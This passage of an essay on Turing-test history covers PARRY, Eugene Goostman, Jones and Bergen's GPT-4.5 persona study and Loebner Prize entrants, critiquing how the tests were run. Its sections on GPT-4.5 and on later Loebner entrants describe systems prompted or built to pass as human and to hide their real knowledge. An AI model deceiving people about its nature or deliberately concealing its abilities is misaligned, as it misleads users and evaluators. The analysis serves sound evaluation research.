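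Only two people interviewed RANDOM-PARRY, and some of its replies may have fit by chance. All of its sentences were about the same few worries, so a random one would often have seemed relevant. The group also didn't try the random version on computer scientists, who might have suspected it. These limitations don't make the original result more convincing, because a test is still weak if a program can pass it through luck and a narrow subject.

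### What separate ratings revealed

Colby and Hilf also sent transcripts of PARRY and of patients to 400 psychiatrists, asking each to rate the replies from 0 to 9 on four of 12 qualities. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six: linguistic noncomprehension (not following what the interviewer said), thought disorder (confused or disconnected thinking), bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. It scored significantly lower on delusions, at 1.51 against 3.06, and did not differ significantly on the other five.

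The psychiatrists who received the RANDOM-PARRY transcripts rated some of the same qualities. The table gives the average ratings, including the scores each set of readers gave the patients. Higher scores are worse, and the last column compares the two programs.

| Quality | Patients | PARRY | Patients | RANDOM-PARRY | PARRY better than random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 0.73 | about 2.2 | 0.51 | 2.83 | not significantly |
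| Thought disorder | 2.29 | 3.78 | 2.99 | 5.94 | yes |
| Bizarreness | about 2.3 | about 3.5 | 2.38 | 4.89 | yes |
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.19 | not significantly |

The readers noticed that something was wrong with RANDOM-PARRY and gave it about twice the patients' score for thought disorder. Yet as a group they did no better than chance at identifying it as the machine. Presumably they took its incoherence as a sign of a very ill patient, a reasonable inference in a psychiatric interview.

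Readers also rated PARRY closer to the patients than RANDOM-PARRY, which ignored the question, was. PARRY's thought disorder rating was about 1.5 points above the patients', while RANDOM-PARRY's was about 3 points above, so choosing replies by rule removed roughly half of the excess. For noncomprehension, the quality closest to understanding, the excess was 1.5 points against 2.3, a reduction of about a third, but the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. Only 25 readers rated RANDOM-PARRY on that quality, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement.

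Readers gave RANDOM-PARRY a score of 2.83, less than a third of the way up the scale of noncomprehension, even though it comprehended nothing. They seem to have attributed most of its failures to thought disorder. Rating comprehension separately is an improvement, but an evasive persona can distort that rating too.

### Weizenbaum's typewriter and Colby's replies

In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, Weizenbaum mocked this kind of validation by announcing a model of infantile autism. The model was a typewriter with no computer attached, and it did not respond at all, which he said was how an autistic patient responds. His picture of autism is crude, but he was right that a machine that does nothing can match a patient whose illness excuses every failure to answer.

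PARRY occasionally gave no reply either. In one demonstration it asked, "You don't believe me?" The interviewer typed "I am doing my best", which PARRY didn't recognize as a yes, and it printed a blank line. When the interviewer typed "S", for silence, PARRY replied, "Can't you think of a decent question to ask?" Colby could fairly have said that a typewriter would never respond to silence that way, or become more paranoid when somebody changed a setting. But the data from RANDOM-PARRY had already supported much the same point as the typewriter example.

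In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) replied to the objections he considered serious. One was that PARRY was an illusion, because people who see it answer a few questions well assume it could answer all the others. Colby said that a model of a paranoid patient has to be paranoid, be a patient and be a person. In his view, PARRY did reasonably well at the first two and failed at the third because it knew too little. That is a fair description, but most people who hear that a program passed for human think of the third requirement.

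Another critic argued that the prewritten sentences alone explained PARRY's results and that the theory was "excess baggage". Colby called this a weighty criticism, but answered that a program still needs rules for choosing among the sentences. He noted that RANDOM-PARRY, which chose at random, had scored 5.94 for thought disorder, against 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for patients. The difference between the two programs is real, but the patients' 2.99 came from the readers who rated RANDOM-PARRY. The readers who rated PARRY gave patients 2.29, so the gap between PARRY and the patients was 1.5 points, not 0.8. Colby also left out noncomprehension, on which choosing by rule had made no significant difference.

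Colby conceded that picking out the machine is not a stringent test, because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype and "almost anything is accepted as being human". In informal experiments in 1971, his group had also found that ordinary judges could not tell a human from a program with limited English when the human joked or otherwise broke the interviewer's expectations. Colby agreed that stronger tests were needed and asked readers to suggest some, adding that most models in the field had relied on looking plausible.

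### Rating comprehension instead

By 1974 the group was measuring comprehension directly. Psychiatrists and graduate students rated how well each interviewee understood the interviewer on a scale from 0 to 9, where higher scores now meant better performance. An earlier PARRY averaged 5.25, its successor PARRY2 averaged 5.48 and patients averaged 7.42. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the program and the patients. Asking readers to pick out the machine could not have shown this improvement, because they were already guessing when they judged the older program.

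Someone designing a test today can copy this by asking raters how well each reply answers the question before it, rather than which witness is the machine. The question to raters should be about the reply, not the speaker, because raters who are thinking about what is wrong with the patient may record a failure to answer as a symptom. They also need to rate a human in the same role, because some of the patients PARRY was compared with were evasive too, and a system shouldn't lose marks for being as vague as the person it imitates.

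The tester can make a version of RANDOM-PARRY for almost any system by shuffling its replies within a conversation, so that each one follows the wrong question. If raters score the shuffled replies nearly as high as the real ones, the format is making them too willing to accept replies that don't fit, and the test needs different questions or a different persona. A current language model speaking as itself would easily outscore its shuffled version, because most of its replies mention the specific thing the user asked about. That would show that the replies fit the questions, but not that they are correct. The same model playing a sullen patient might barely outscore its shuffled version, and the tester would learn this before drawing any conclusion from the transcript.

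## Personas that excuse ignorance: from Eugene Goostman to GPT-4.5

PARRY's bad replies looked like symptoms. Those of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that the programmers Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko began building in 2001, looked like the mistakes of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, writing in a second language. In 2014, ten of 30 judges failed to recognise it as a machine, and the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, though many scientists objected. By 2025, GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was beating real people at the test by playing a 19-year-old. Both systems relied on a young character, but GPT-4.5's served largely to hide the extent of its knowledge.

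### What being 13 and foreign excused

Veselov explained why Goostman is 13 in the University of Reading's press release about the result, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). Goostman could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". His age also explains cheek, silly jokes and a lack of interest in the question, which a judge would be slower to forgive in an adult.

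Writing in a second language excuses a different fault, badly formed sentences. Warwick and Shah (2015), who organised the contest, print the ten conversations in which judges failed to spot Goostman in *Can machines think?* In the first, the judge asks what it had for breakfast, and it refuses to answer "such a provocative question". She corrects its grammar, calls it "a bit rude" and insists that she is very calm, adding "are you?" Goostman tells her not to bother it "with the fact that you are very calm . . . are mine". The program seems to have copied her sentence and swapped the pronouns, much as ELIZA did, but got the last one wrong. A fluent adult would hardly write that, but from a Ukrainian schoolboy it looks like poor English, and the judge goes on to tell it that she comes from Dorset.

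In The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014), Veselov said that Goostman works from predetermined answers and changes the direction of the conversation with a question when it has no answer. The journal also asked the program 23 questions from the Proust Questionnaire, an old parlour game about personal tastes. On a generous count, four of the replies are answers. Most of the others are refusals, questions in return or offers to change the subject. Goostman names its guinea pig twice, as its hero in real life and as its current state of mind.

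Veselov told the broadcaster RFE/RL that most of the judges' questions were along the lines of "Hi, how are you?" and "Where are you from?", the kind a fictional biography answers best. Some judges asked harder questions, such as what colour the red car is, but many "didn't know how to ask tricky questions". When the interviewer asked whether the team had picked a teenager because people expect less skilful answers from one, Veselov said that this might have been part of the reasoning, but that anyone can say they don't know the answer to a question.

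Goostman's talkative persona also used up time. Slate (2014) pointed out that the more Goostman could talk at length in a socially acceptable way, the longer it could fill the conversation with prepared text. It picked up only an occasional word from the judge, such as "Manchester" or "doctor", to keep some connection to what the judge had said.

### How ten judges became a pass

Goostman had come close before. In June 2012, it won a contest for the centenary of Turing's birth by convincing judges 29 per cent of the time that it was a 13-year-old boy, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). The contest took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker, and 30 judges talked to five programs and 25 hidden humans (Owano, 2012).

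The 2014 contest, at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June, again had 30 judges and five programs. Each judge held five tests, one with each program. In every test, the judge had five minutes to question a human and a machine on opposite sides of the screen, which left about two and a half minutes for each.

The instructions, though sensible for a public event, made it easier for Goostman to pass as a boy who wouldn't say much about himself. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves but not to reveal their identity or personal information, so a real person might also refuse a personal question. They told the judges to be courteous and warned them that some of the witnesses might be children.

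One of the judges who took Goostman for a human was a robotics expert. Goostman answered three of this judge's six questions, all with facts about its character (height, sex and age). It declined to give its weight, citing its grandfather's advice about not volunteering information, and declined to list its qualifications or describe what it was aware of at that moment. The judge also marked the man on the other side of the screen as human, although the organisers had told all the judges that one witness in each pair was a machine.

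The score sheet allowed this because judges marked each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. A second article, *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), explains that "unsure" about the machine counted as a failure to identify it. The press release claimed that Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of the judges, or ten of 30, that it was human, but the true number could be lower because those ten could include judges who were unsure.

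The pass mark of 30 per cent comes from Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. The organisers therefore pass a machine if interrogators are wrong about it at least 30 per cent of the time. Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that it is the only place where he gave figures for the test. They also cite his 1952 broadcast, in which he said that the machine must fool a considerable portion of a jury of non-experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that Turing never made the number a condition for passing.

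Aaronson's reading of the sentence is better. Turing was forecasting how well programs would do by a certain date, and he didn't write that doing that well would show a machine could think. The misreading is common. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Turing had proposed 30 per cent as the point at which people might call a machine "thinking". Goostman also passed that mark very narrowly, since one more correct judge would have brought its score down to exactly 30 per cent.

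### The argument over Goostman

Aaronson tried a version of the program that was available online. He asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Goostman replied, "I can't make a choice right now", and added that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has "just two". Aaronson then asked for a straightforward answer about an ant, and it repeated its answer about the camel word for word.

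Aaronson remarked that at 13 he had known how many legs a camel has. A generous judge could suppose that the boy was joking, as teenagers do. The repeated answer is harder to excuse. Aaronson had changed the question and the program gave the same reply, so it failed the testable definition of understanding as well as getting the biology wrong.

Shieber made a broader criticism in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He said Goostman combined ELIZA's techniques with a character who had built-in excuses. He thought anyone slightly familiar with chatbots could have exposed it quickly, but the judges apparently lacked that familiarity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also rejected the result, although it would have won him a $20,000 bet, payable to charity, that a machine would pass by 2029.

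Warwick and Shah object that critics like these already knew they were talking to a bot when they went online and said it was obviously one, whereas judges in a real test have to work this out. In support, they describe an Oxford philosopher who took part in nine tests with his students in 2008. The group wrote in a journal that telling the machines from the humans had been easy, but they had got only five of the nine right.

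This is a good objection to anyone who says they would never have been fooled, but it doesn't make Goostman's replies any better. "Maybe, three?" is a wrong answer about a camel whether or not the questioner knows who is answering. The judges could also have asked Aaronson's questions, since the organisers had told them that one of the two witnesses was a machine.

Veselov defended Goostman by saying that adults don't know everything either and that many people make mistakes in English. He also pointed out, correctly, that Turing had asked for average interrogators. But Goostman's ignorance didn't fit its character well. RFE/RL noted that it still named Leonid Kuchma as president of Ukraine, nearly a decade after he had left office. Veselov said the team had avoided updating its facts because new patterns can interfere with old ones. One of Aaronson's readers typed "Where do you live?" in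 Ukrainian and reported that Goostman couldn't understand it. Many people in Odessa speak Russian at home, but a schoolboy there would understand that question. A persona that excuses ignorance of some subjects makes ignorance of others more suspicious, but the judge has to think to ask about them.

Goostman also repeats stock phrases across transcripts. "And I forgot to ask you where you are from" appears in Aaronson's conversation and in both of the 2014 conversations described above. "Oooh. Anything else?" appears in the conversations with the robotics expert and Aaronson, and in the Proust Questionnaire. Each judge talked to Goostman once, for a few minutes, and so had little chance of noticing the repetition.

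The two sides disagreed much less than the headlines suggested about whether the program understood anything. Aaronson reports that Veselov called the result "no scientific breakthrough". In The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test*, one of the program's makers said that it had not yet proved its sentience. Veselov told RFE/RL that what passed the test was, in a way, a "literary and psychological creation". Warwick and Shah wrote that passing has "no relationship with human-like intelligence" and shows only that a machine can converse well enough to fool people for a short time. This view is more defensible than the one in their other article from the same year, which treats the contest as an "operational test of intelligence", and the two are hard to reconcile.

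### GPT-4.5 plays a 19-year-old

Goostman's judges could call both witnesses human, but *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) made the interrogator choose which one was human. Jones and Bergen posted their first results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the paper in May 2026 with a longer test added.

The participants in the first two studies were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages of up to 300 characters with a human and a machine, then judged which was the human. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so speed wouldn't give it away. The 1,023 games had a median length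 of eight messages and 4.2 minutes, so a witness typically wrote about four messages.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and facts that the other participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. In the persona prompt, they also asked the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang, to keep its replies very short and not to show wide knowledge. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that received only the basic prompt.

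| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent, which multiplied its odds of winning by about five. The model's abilities were the same under both prompts, and the researchers assigned the witnesses at random, so the gap came from the manner the model was prompted to adopt.

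The instructions probably help by keeping replies short, which leaves an interrogator few claims to check and avoids the neat paragraphs that people associate with AI. The persona's reserved personality explains why the replies are short. Slang hides the model's usual polite style, and a teenager with narrow interests can say he has no idea without arousing suspicion. Interrogators cited a witness's style more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their verdicts.

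In the lower half of the table, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it could discuss poetry or solve equations. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 36 per cent of the time overall, against ELIZA's 23 per cent, which suggests some advantage, but it wasn't significantly better in either group of interrogators. If win rates tracked understanding, both models should have been far ahead of ELIZA.

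Jones and Bergen chose the persona by trying five prompts on seven language models and keeping what worked best. This was a legitimate way to prepare for the main studies, which used new games and preregistered hypotheses. But it meant selecting the character for its effect on interrogators, much as Goostman's makers had years of contests to learn what judges would accept.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

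A longer conversation might expose a thin character. In 2015 Warwick and Shah thought it would be extremely difficult for a machine to fool anyone for 20 minutes. For the third study, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59.3 per cent), LLaMa-3.1 won 84 of 151 (55.6 per cent) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8 per cent). The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance statistically, but interrogators clearly could not pick out either language model.

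The extra time may have helped the interrogators slightly. Comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's can't show this, because they are different models. LLaMa-3.1 allows a fairer comparison, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 64.7 per cent in the five-minute tests to 55.6 per cent in the 15-minute ones. A drop of that size could easily be chance, but in the five-minute studies interrogators had also done better against LLaMa in the games that lasted longer.

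The 15-minute study shows that the persona held up for longer. It had no games without the persona, so it can't show how much the persona contributed to GPT-5's score. Newer models may need less help working out how to sound human.

### Can tricks alone beat a real person?

Jones and Bergen defend the use of a persona by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting it is an AI. Developers could also train the persona's manner into a model, which would then need no prompt. These are good reasons to accept that GPT-4.5 passed the test.

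They also reply to the suggestion that the models passed through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. They argue that such tricks alone could not win a three-party test, though superficial faults might lose it, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

The results give this reply some support. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa scored about the same, but the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and LLaMa's by only 18. If the instructions alone explained the gains, they should have helped both models about equally. GPT-4.5 was evidently better at carrying them out, and ELIZA couldn't have carried them out at all. Staying in character while a stranger asks unexpected questions takes real skill with language.

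But seeming more human than half of the people is easier than it sounds. As Jones and Bergen explain, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and AI systems behave. If they expect an AI to be polite, thorough and well informed, a curt witness has an advantage over a person who is polite and thorough. Comparing the two side by side doesn't remove that advantage and may increase it. ELIZA won some rounds because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude.

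A perfect copy of a human witness would win half its games, so GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent is a sign that something besides resemblance to people was involved. Jones and Bergen suggest that some people naturally come across as more human than others and that a machine can do the same. They also allow that the human witnesses, who weren't coached in how to seem human, might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

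Jones and Bergen's claim that tricks *alone* are not enough needs a test that their study didn't include. They tested capable models with and without the persona, and ELIZA, a very simple program, as a therapist, but they did not test a simple program as a bored teenager. Such a program might choose from a few hundred short, lower-case replies, with slang and the odd typing error, and ask "wbu" whenever it found no keyword. If it won about as often as ELIZA, they would be right. If it won 40 or 50 per cent of its games, much of GPT-4.5's success would look like a matter of style. Their view is probably correct for 15-minute conversations, in which a short list of replies would start to repeat, but it is less certain for four replies in five minutes.

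Whether a persona counts as a trick depends on what the tester wants to measure. In a study of chatbot fraud, the persona is part of the threat, because a fraudster would use one too. It is a confounding factor for someone studying comprehension, since it can double the score while comprehension stays the same. Jones and Bergen lean towards the first use, and suggest treating the test as a measure of humanlikeness, to which intelligence is only one of the things that might contribute.

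### When the persona hides knowledge

Goostman's makers had a program that knew too little to pass for an ordinary adult, whereas GPT-4.5 could be identified as a machine because it answered more questions than any person could and wrote better prose than most people type. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by showing what they knew. Turing had expected machines to get sums wrong on purpose so that they could pass as human.

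The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 to convince people that it was human, but apparently the model didn't work out that this meant holding back. Bergen interprets this as a sign that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". Goostman was the reverse, since its makers knew very well what judges would accept but their program could do little else.

An evaluator should therefore read a language model's non-answers differently from Goostman's. When Goostman avoided a question, the most likely explanation was that it had no answer stored. When a language model in character types "no idea", it may not know, or it may know and be following its instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model playing a teenager would say "no idea" to a history question 80 per cent of the time if it knew the answer and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. The reply would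 then lower the odds that it knew by only about 16 per cent. An evaluator who marked the reply as a failure would be measuring how closely the model followed its prompt.

Testers who control the prompt can check whether a model's ignorance comes from its persona by asking the same questions without the persona. If the model then answers correctly and copes with changes to the questions, the ignorance came from the persona. Without the persona of a boy from Odessa, Goostman would have had the same stored answers, but its mistakes would have been harder to excuse. Testers who don't control the prompt, such as a buyer watching a supplier's demonstration, should ask to see it before they judge the transcript. Anyone who publishes a win rate should print the prompt beside it.

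## Whimsy, small talk and insults: what the Loebner Prize rewarded

PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize in 1991 with a rambling, jokey way of talking, and half the judges took it for a person. Unlike Goostman, whose persona was a boy from Odessa, it had no story that judges could compare with its answers. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up the prize as an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation. He offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and a much smaller sum each year for the entry the judges found most human.

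### The first contest

The contest's planning committee, which included Weizenbaum and Dennett, thought no program had any chance in an open conversation, so it added two rules. Shieber, a referee at the contest, describes both in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The first limited everyone to a single topic at each terminal. The second banned "trickery or guile" and required the judges to respond as they would to another person. The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computing.

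The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Six programs were to compete alongside four hidden humans, known as confederates, but the rented computers failed and only two of the humans could take part. Shieber says the resulting delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven, though Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, gives the length as fourteen minutes. In the excerpts Shieber prints, PC Therapist took between 61 and 85 seconds to reply, so a judge with seven minutes would have seen about five replies.

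Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between the supposed programs and the supposed people. The organisers had told them there were at least two of each. On average the judges ranked both humans above all the programs. PC Therapist, by the programmer Joseph Weintraub, came next and won $1,500.

| Program's topic | Judges who took it for human (of ten) |
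|---|---|
| Whimsical conversation (PC Therapist) | 5 |
| Dissatisfactions in relationships (by Kenneth Colby) | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | 1 |
| Small talk | 0 |
| Burgundy wines | 0 |
| Dry martinis | 0 |

Neither the two programs that had to discuss facts about drinks nor the one that made small talk fooled anybody, so an undemanding topic was not enough by itself. A childish character was not enough either. When one judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, asked the second-grade program about maths, it replied, "Acts are the way we make changes." She told Seibel that it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". She said the biggest giveaways were that programs repeated themselves and didn't answer the question.

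Seibel also describes what amounts to a rough control. At their interviews, the people who had answered the advertisement talked to ELIZA for a few minutes on a laptop with no cables attached. The interviewers then asked whether they had been talking to a human or a computer, and more than half said a human. The contest winner did no better with ten members of this group than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, had done with the whole group. However, conditions at the contest were different, and the judges may have been warier by then.

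### A style entered as a topic

Weintraub told Discover (1992) that he got the idea for PC Therapist in 1986, while playing with a version of ELIZA that he found repetitive and boring. His program added a large stock of jokes and sayings, but it still repeated people's words back to them. When one judge said she was ready for some fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, it gave quite a good reply, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then copied her words, asking why she needed to tell it that she was ready for some fun, and added a long groan.

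Later the first judge complained that the program was trying to make things difficult for her, and added, "aren't you?" The program copied this too, swapping the pronouns and ending with "difficult for you aren't i?" Another judge said that he couldn't claim to understand a question, but that a poet's whimsy was one thing and most people's another. The program replied, "How do you know you can t say you understand the question", and then repeated the rest of his sentence word for word. He decided that it was a machine, but the first judge took it for a human and ranked it above both of the real people.

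Shieber argues that "whimsical conversation", which Weintraub entered as a topic, is actually a style. A program that claims to know about Burgundy can get its facts wrong, but a whimsical program that ignores the question or produces nonsense is still behaving as described. Occasionally a reply happens to fit so well that a judge takes it for real conversation. Shieber calls the entry "unfalsifiable" because its topic protected it however badly it performed.

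Shieber gave the name "PARRY's finesse" to the strategy of choosing a role in which failing to make sense is normal behaviour. The name comes from PARRY, a program whose failures to answer looked like symptoms of paranoia. Shieber distinguishes the finesse from what Dennett called parrying, which means printing a canned reply when the program has nothing better. Any program can parry, and the finesse makes its canned replies seem normal for the role.

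Judges who excuse a program's irrelevant replies as whimsy shouldn't count its relevant replies in its favour. If a whimsical person is just as likely as the program to reply irrelevantly, the two are also equally likely to reply relevantly, so a relevant reply doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

### The questions that the rules barred

At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery under the rules, and the referees had discussed that technique the night before. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rules.

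The committee and the referees had tried to define a fair question as one you might ask a stranger sitting next to you on an aeroplane. Shieber tests this definition on the topic of Washington, DC. A traveller might ask whether the city has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket. It would be odd to ask whether there are many marmosets in Washington, but fine to ask whether there are many in the Washington zoo, unless that question changes the topic to marmosets, as one referee thought it did.

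The topic rule caused trouble during the contest. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, a hidden human whose topic was Shakespeare, why people had called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees standing behind her were unsure whether the rule allowed the question, and a stricter referee would have stopped it. She typed "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. To give that answer, she had to know the play and something about Cuomo, and see what Hamlet and Cuomo had in common. Her answer is therefore far better evidence of understanding than anything in PC Therapist's transcript.

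The committee had a reasonable motive for these rules. It wanted to rank the programs, and an open test couldn't have done that because they would all have failed immediately. But the judges also drew a line between people and programs, which was meant to show whether any program could pass as a person, and the rules made that result less reliable. Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who was trying to give a program common sense, told Discover that the more you restrict the question, "the harder it is to tell if something is actually intelligent". Dennett had warned in 1985 that restricting judges leads people to overestimate programs badly. In the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's.

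### People who looked like machines

Clay told judges that it was bad luck to name the Scottish play and pointed out the sinister "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches. Nearly everyone asked for her favourite play, and to amuse herself she gave a different answer each time. Three judges took her for a computer, though she was a person, at least one of them because no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". GPT-4.5 had the same problem when it played no character.

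In 1991, judges mistook humans for programs in three of 20 cases (15 per cent) and programs for humans in eight of 60 (13 per cent). They mistook PC Therapist, the winning program, for a human half the time, so a real person was only 1.7 times as likely as PC Therapist to be judged human.

Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993) printed transcripts from the third contest, held in December 1993. Five of the eight judges, all from the media, mistook a person discussing abortion for software. This person agreed that abortion was murder, denied having said so, claimed to be pro-life, then announced, "I'm pro-choice. I have been decieving you." Asked why, the person replied, "I love a good argument." Two judges also thought a person who discussed martial arts in imperfect English was software.

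The abortion witness was inconsistent on purpose and could explain why when asked, which no program in the contest could have done. Yet most of the judges counted the inconsistency against the witness and seem to have ignored the explanation. Perhaps they had learned by then to expect contradictions from programs, without learning to ask for the reasons behind them.

### Epstein and Loebner reply

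Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, disputed how much the rules had helped PC Therapist. Shieber had noticed that after the equipment failed, a judge who called a human a computer also had to call a computer a human, because the instructions required judges to count at least two terminals as people. Epstein answered that this requirement could have forced only two errors. He added that three of the five judges who took PC Therapist for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people, which the instructions did not require.

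Epstein was right about the numbers, since removing two errors still leaves six of the eight. His last point shows only that the judges were sincere. Shieber replied that PARRY's finesse explained the result, and Epstein's remarks elsewhere support that explanation. Epstein told Discover that society is tolerant of "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and accepts them as human even when they talk nonsense. He also conceded that the program might have won for the wrong reasons. The committee was worried enough to favour programs with clear subjects in 1992.

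Shieber explained a broader objection with an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the next year's entrants build bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs after the 1991 contest.

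Loebner replied that he had insisted on a prize every year so that people could take their time, knowing there would always be another contest. He also thought that a serious effort to fly with springs might have taught people something useful about springs. This is a fair defence of tinkering, but the entrants' accounts mostly support Shieber. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, quotes Loebner's hope that the contest would "serve as a tool to measure the state of the art". For years it could not do that, because writing a program that understood more was not the best way to win.

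### What the later entrants did

Weintraub won again in December 1992 with the topic "men vs. women". Although this sounds like a real subject, his methods were the same as before. Shieber commented that "bigger springs had prevailed". In 1993 Weintraub chose "liberal or conservative" and won again, his third prize in a row according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994).

By then the program's replies had become ruder. It told a judge who described himself as a liberal that liberals were wimps. When he asked whether conservatives care about people, it replied, "A conservative is a liberal who was mugged the night before." He objected, correctly, that this was trite and did not answer his question. But people do say such things in political arguments, where a joke at the other side's expense often takes the place of an answer.

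The program that came second in 1993 discussed bad marriages. It said that it was a psychoanalyst and that the rules prevented it from revealing anything personal, then asked the judge to invent a marriage if he didn't have a bad one. The people at the other terminals talked freely about their families and cars, so the programmers probably made up this rule as an excuse. Judges can't tell which rules are real unless somebody gives them a list.

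Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University put more work into ordinary conversation. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes a program he developed over four years and entered in the first three contests. He improved it by having it chat constantly with people in TinyMUDs, text-based meeting places on the early internet.

In 1993 the topic for Mauldin's program was pets, and it gave some relevant replies. Asked about turtles, it said that they "don't seem to have emotions". Asked whether it had ever had a cat, it replied, "What a coincidence! I have two cats". But when the judge asked whether snakes have any value as pets, it talked about cat people, and when he asked who we are to decide which animals have worth, it replied, "Go on." It came third of the three programs. One conversation isn't enough to show that it was better than Weintraub's program, but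 it made more claims about its topic, and a judge could tell when it hadn't answered the question.

Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, also tried to answer questions. In 1995 Loebner's contest dropped the topic restriction, so Whalen invented a character with a narrow life. According to Hutchens, the character was a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. Whalen gave him a story about a stolen radio and prepared answers to the questions it was likely to prompt. When asked where he worked, the cleaner named the university and the building. But he had also called the judge an "asshole", and when she asked about it he could only say "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me."

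PC Therapist won that year too, though its conversation was no better. When a judge asked it "Who is Muddy Waters?", meaning the blues singer, it replied with a saying about drinking water. All the judges worked in the computer industry and could ask whatever they liked, and Hutchens says that the programs did considerably worse than before. Whalen thought he had lost because he refused to use non sequiturs. Judges had less patience with "I don't know" than with a reply about something else. Programmers therefore learned to hide the limits of a program's knowledge, although Weizenbaum had wanted a later version of ELIZA to reveal them.

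### Winning in a month

Jason Hutchens entered in 1996 to show that the contest was futile. He gave himself the 29 days of February to write a program called HeX, reasoning that if it beat systems that had taken years, the contest must be flawed. HeX won, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. Hutchens called his method cheating, although he broke no rules.

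He began by reading the transcripts of every earlier contest. He decided that word-for-word repetition was the surest sign of a program, so HeX would never use a prepared reply twice. He also thought longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. After reading an article by one of the hidden humans in the 1994 contest, who believed the judges had found him the most human because he was obnoxious and irritable, he decided to give HeX human emotions.

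HeX tried a series of methods in order on each sentence. It first looked for keywords with a prepared reply. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and made-up words, and answered those with a joke. Next it tried a module that strung words together according to which words had followed each other in its training text, and used the result if it contained at least two keywords. If that failed, it put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates, so "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is". As a last resort, it replied that the judge's grammar was bad.

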